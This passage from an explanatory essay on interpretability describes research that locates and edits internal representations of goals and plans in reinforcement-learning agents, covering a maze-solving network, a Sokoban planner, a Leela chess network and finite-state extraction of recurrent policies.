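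In 5,239 runs, the network had to choose at some point between the way to the cheese and the way to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to walk there. Neither the cheese nor the corner alone therefore describes the network's behaviour well.

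About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid corresponding to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the location of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with ones from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the choice point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

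The researchers then edited the channels directly. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often made the network walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This became harder the further the target was from the usual route to the top-right corner. In mazes 13 squares wide, a measure of how reliably the network headed for the chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers did not find.

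They could also weaken the pull of the cheese by subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese, but adding this difference did not strengthen the pull. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the network away. These asymmetries show that the researchers could steer the network without fully understanding it.

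A program extracted from behaviour in ordinary training mazes could say "go to the top right" and leave out the cheese entirely. With more varied mazes, an extractor might find something like this:

```
if distance_to_cheese < d: go to cheese
else:                      go to corner
```

The program would be a useful summary of what the network does, but not of how it does it. Overwriting the program's single variable for the cheese's location would control where the agent goes. Watching the network's moves would not reveal that it instead holds this location in at least eleven places, or that editing those places only partly redirects the agent.

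Internal evidence can also distinguish networks that fail in similar ways. The maze network represents the cheese's location, whereas experiments by Trinh and colleagues suggest that a CoinRun agent's late-layer activations do not represent the coin. An engineer might redirect the maze network by editing its activations, but the CoinRun agent would probably need more training. On the representational view of goals, the two networks differ in what they pursue as well as in how easy they are to repair.

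### Plans inside a Sokoban network

More recent studies have found plans as well as targets. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to read a trained agent's intended moves from its activations, and found signs that it forms plans by searching. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues explain much of how such a network forms its plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025).

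They found that many channels stand for a direction. If the "right" channel is active at a square, the network will push a box right when it arrives there. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a little at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

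Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they erased the memory in the 59 channels they had identified as holding paths, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent depart from its planned action in 86.3% of cases. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

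They also found that the activations in the path channels do not reflect a path's length, even though training deducted 0.1 points for each step. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path is the first to connect a box to its target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An extractor given only ordinary play would probably produce a program that compares path lengths and picks the shorter path. That program would match the agent's choices nearly all the time but misrepresent how the agent makes them.

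Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, and they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Their explanation is detailed, but it is in words and diagrams, so nobody could run it in place of the network.

### A chess network that finds the right move and rejects it

A chess network shows why code for one internal algorithm may not predict behaviour. Earlier research found that a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead, representing future moves before choosing its next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then asked whether the network plays the moves its look-ahead finds.

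They read off the move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Future moves of the correct solution were present in the activations, and disrupting them made the correct move less likely. The later layers replaced the correct move with a safer one, often a quiet move instead of a sacrifice.

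To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar shift led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved.

Leela's preference for safety in these positions did not match its training objective. When the researchers ran the search that supplies its training targets, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The network's estimate of who would win also favoured the correct move in 97% of the puzzles. As in CoinRun, one part of the network seems to assign value to something that the part choosing the moves does not act on.

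A program derived from the look-ahead alone would wrongly predict that the network plays the winning sacrifice. One distilled from the network's moves would predict the safe move but would not show that the network had found the better one. Code that describes the policy properly would have to include the look-ahead, the preference for safety and how the two compete.

### Code for a whole policy

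None of these studies of mazes, Sokoban or chess yields code for a whole policy, but an older line of work comes closer. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converts a recurrent policy into a Moore machine, with a finite set of states, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), a follow-up, explains the conversion. A small network compresses each hidden state into a few units that can only take the values −1, 0 and 1, then reconstructs the state from those values. Two such units allow nine possible codes. The observations go through the same kind of compression. Once both are discrete, the policy's entire behaviour fits into a table.

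Such a machine is a complete program, and it is tied more closely to the network's internals than a decision tree fitted to actions, because its states come from the network's memory. But its states and observations are unlabeled strings of −1s, 0s and 1s, so the table, like a decision tree, contains no explicit goal. A reader would still have to work out what each state represents, perhaps by forcing the network into that state and watching where the agent goes.
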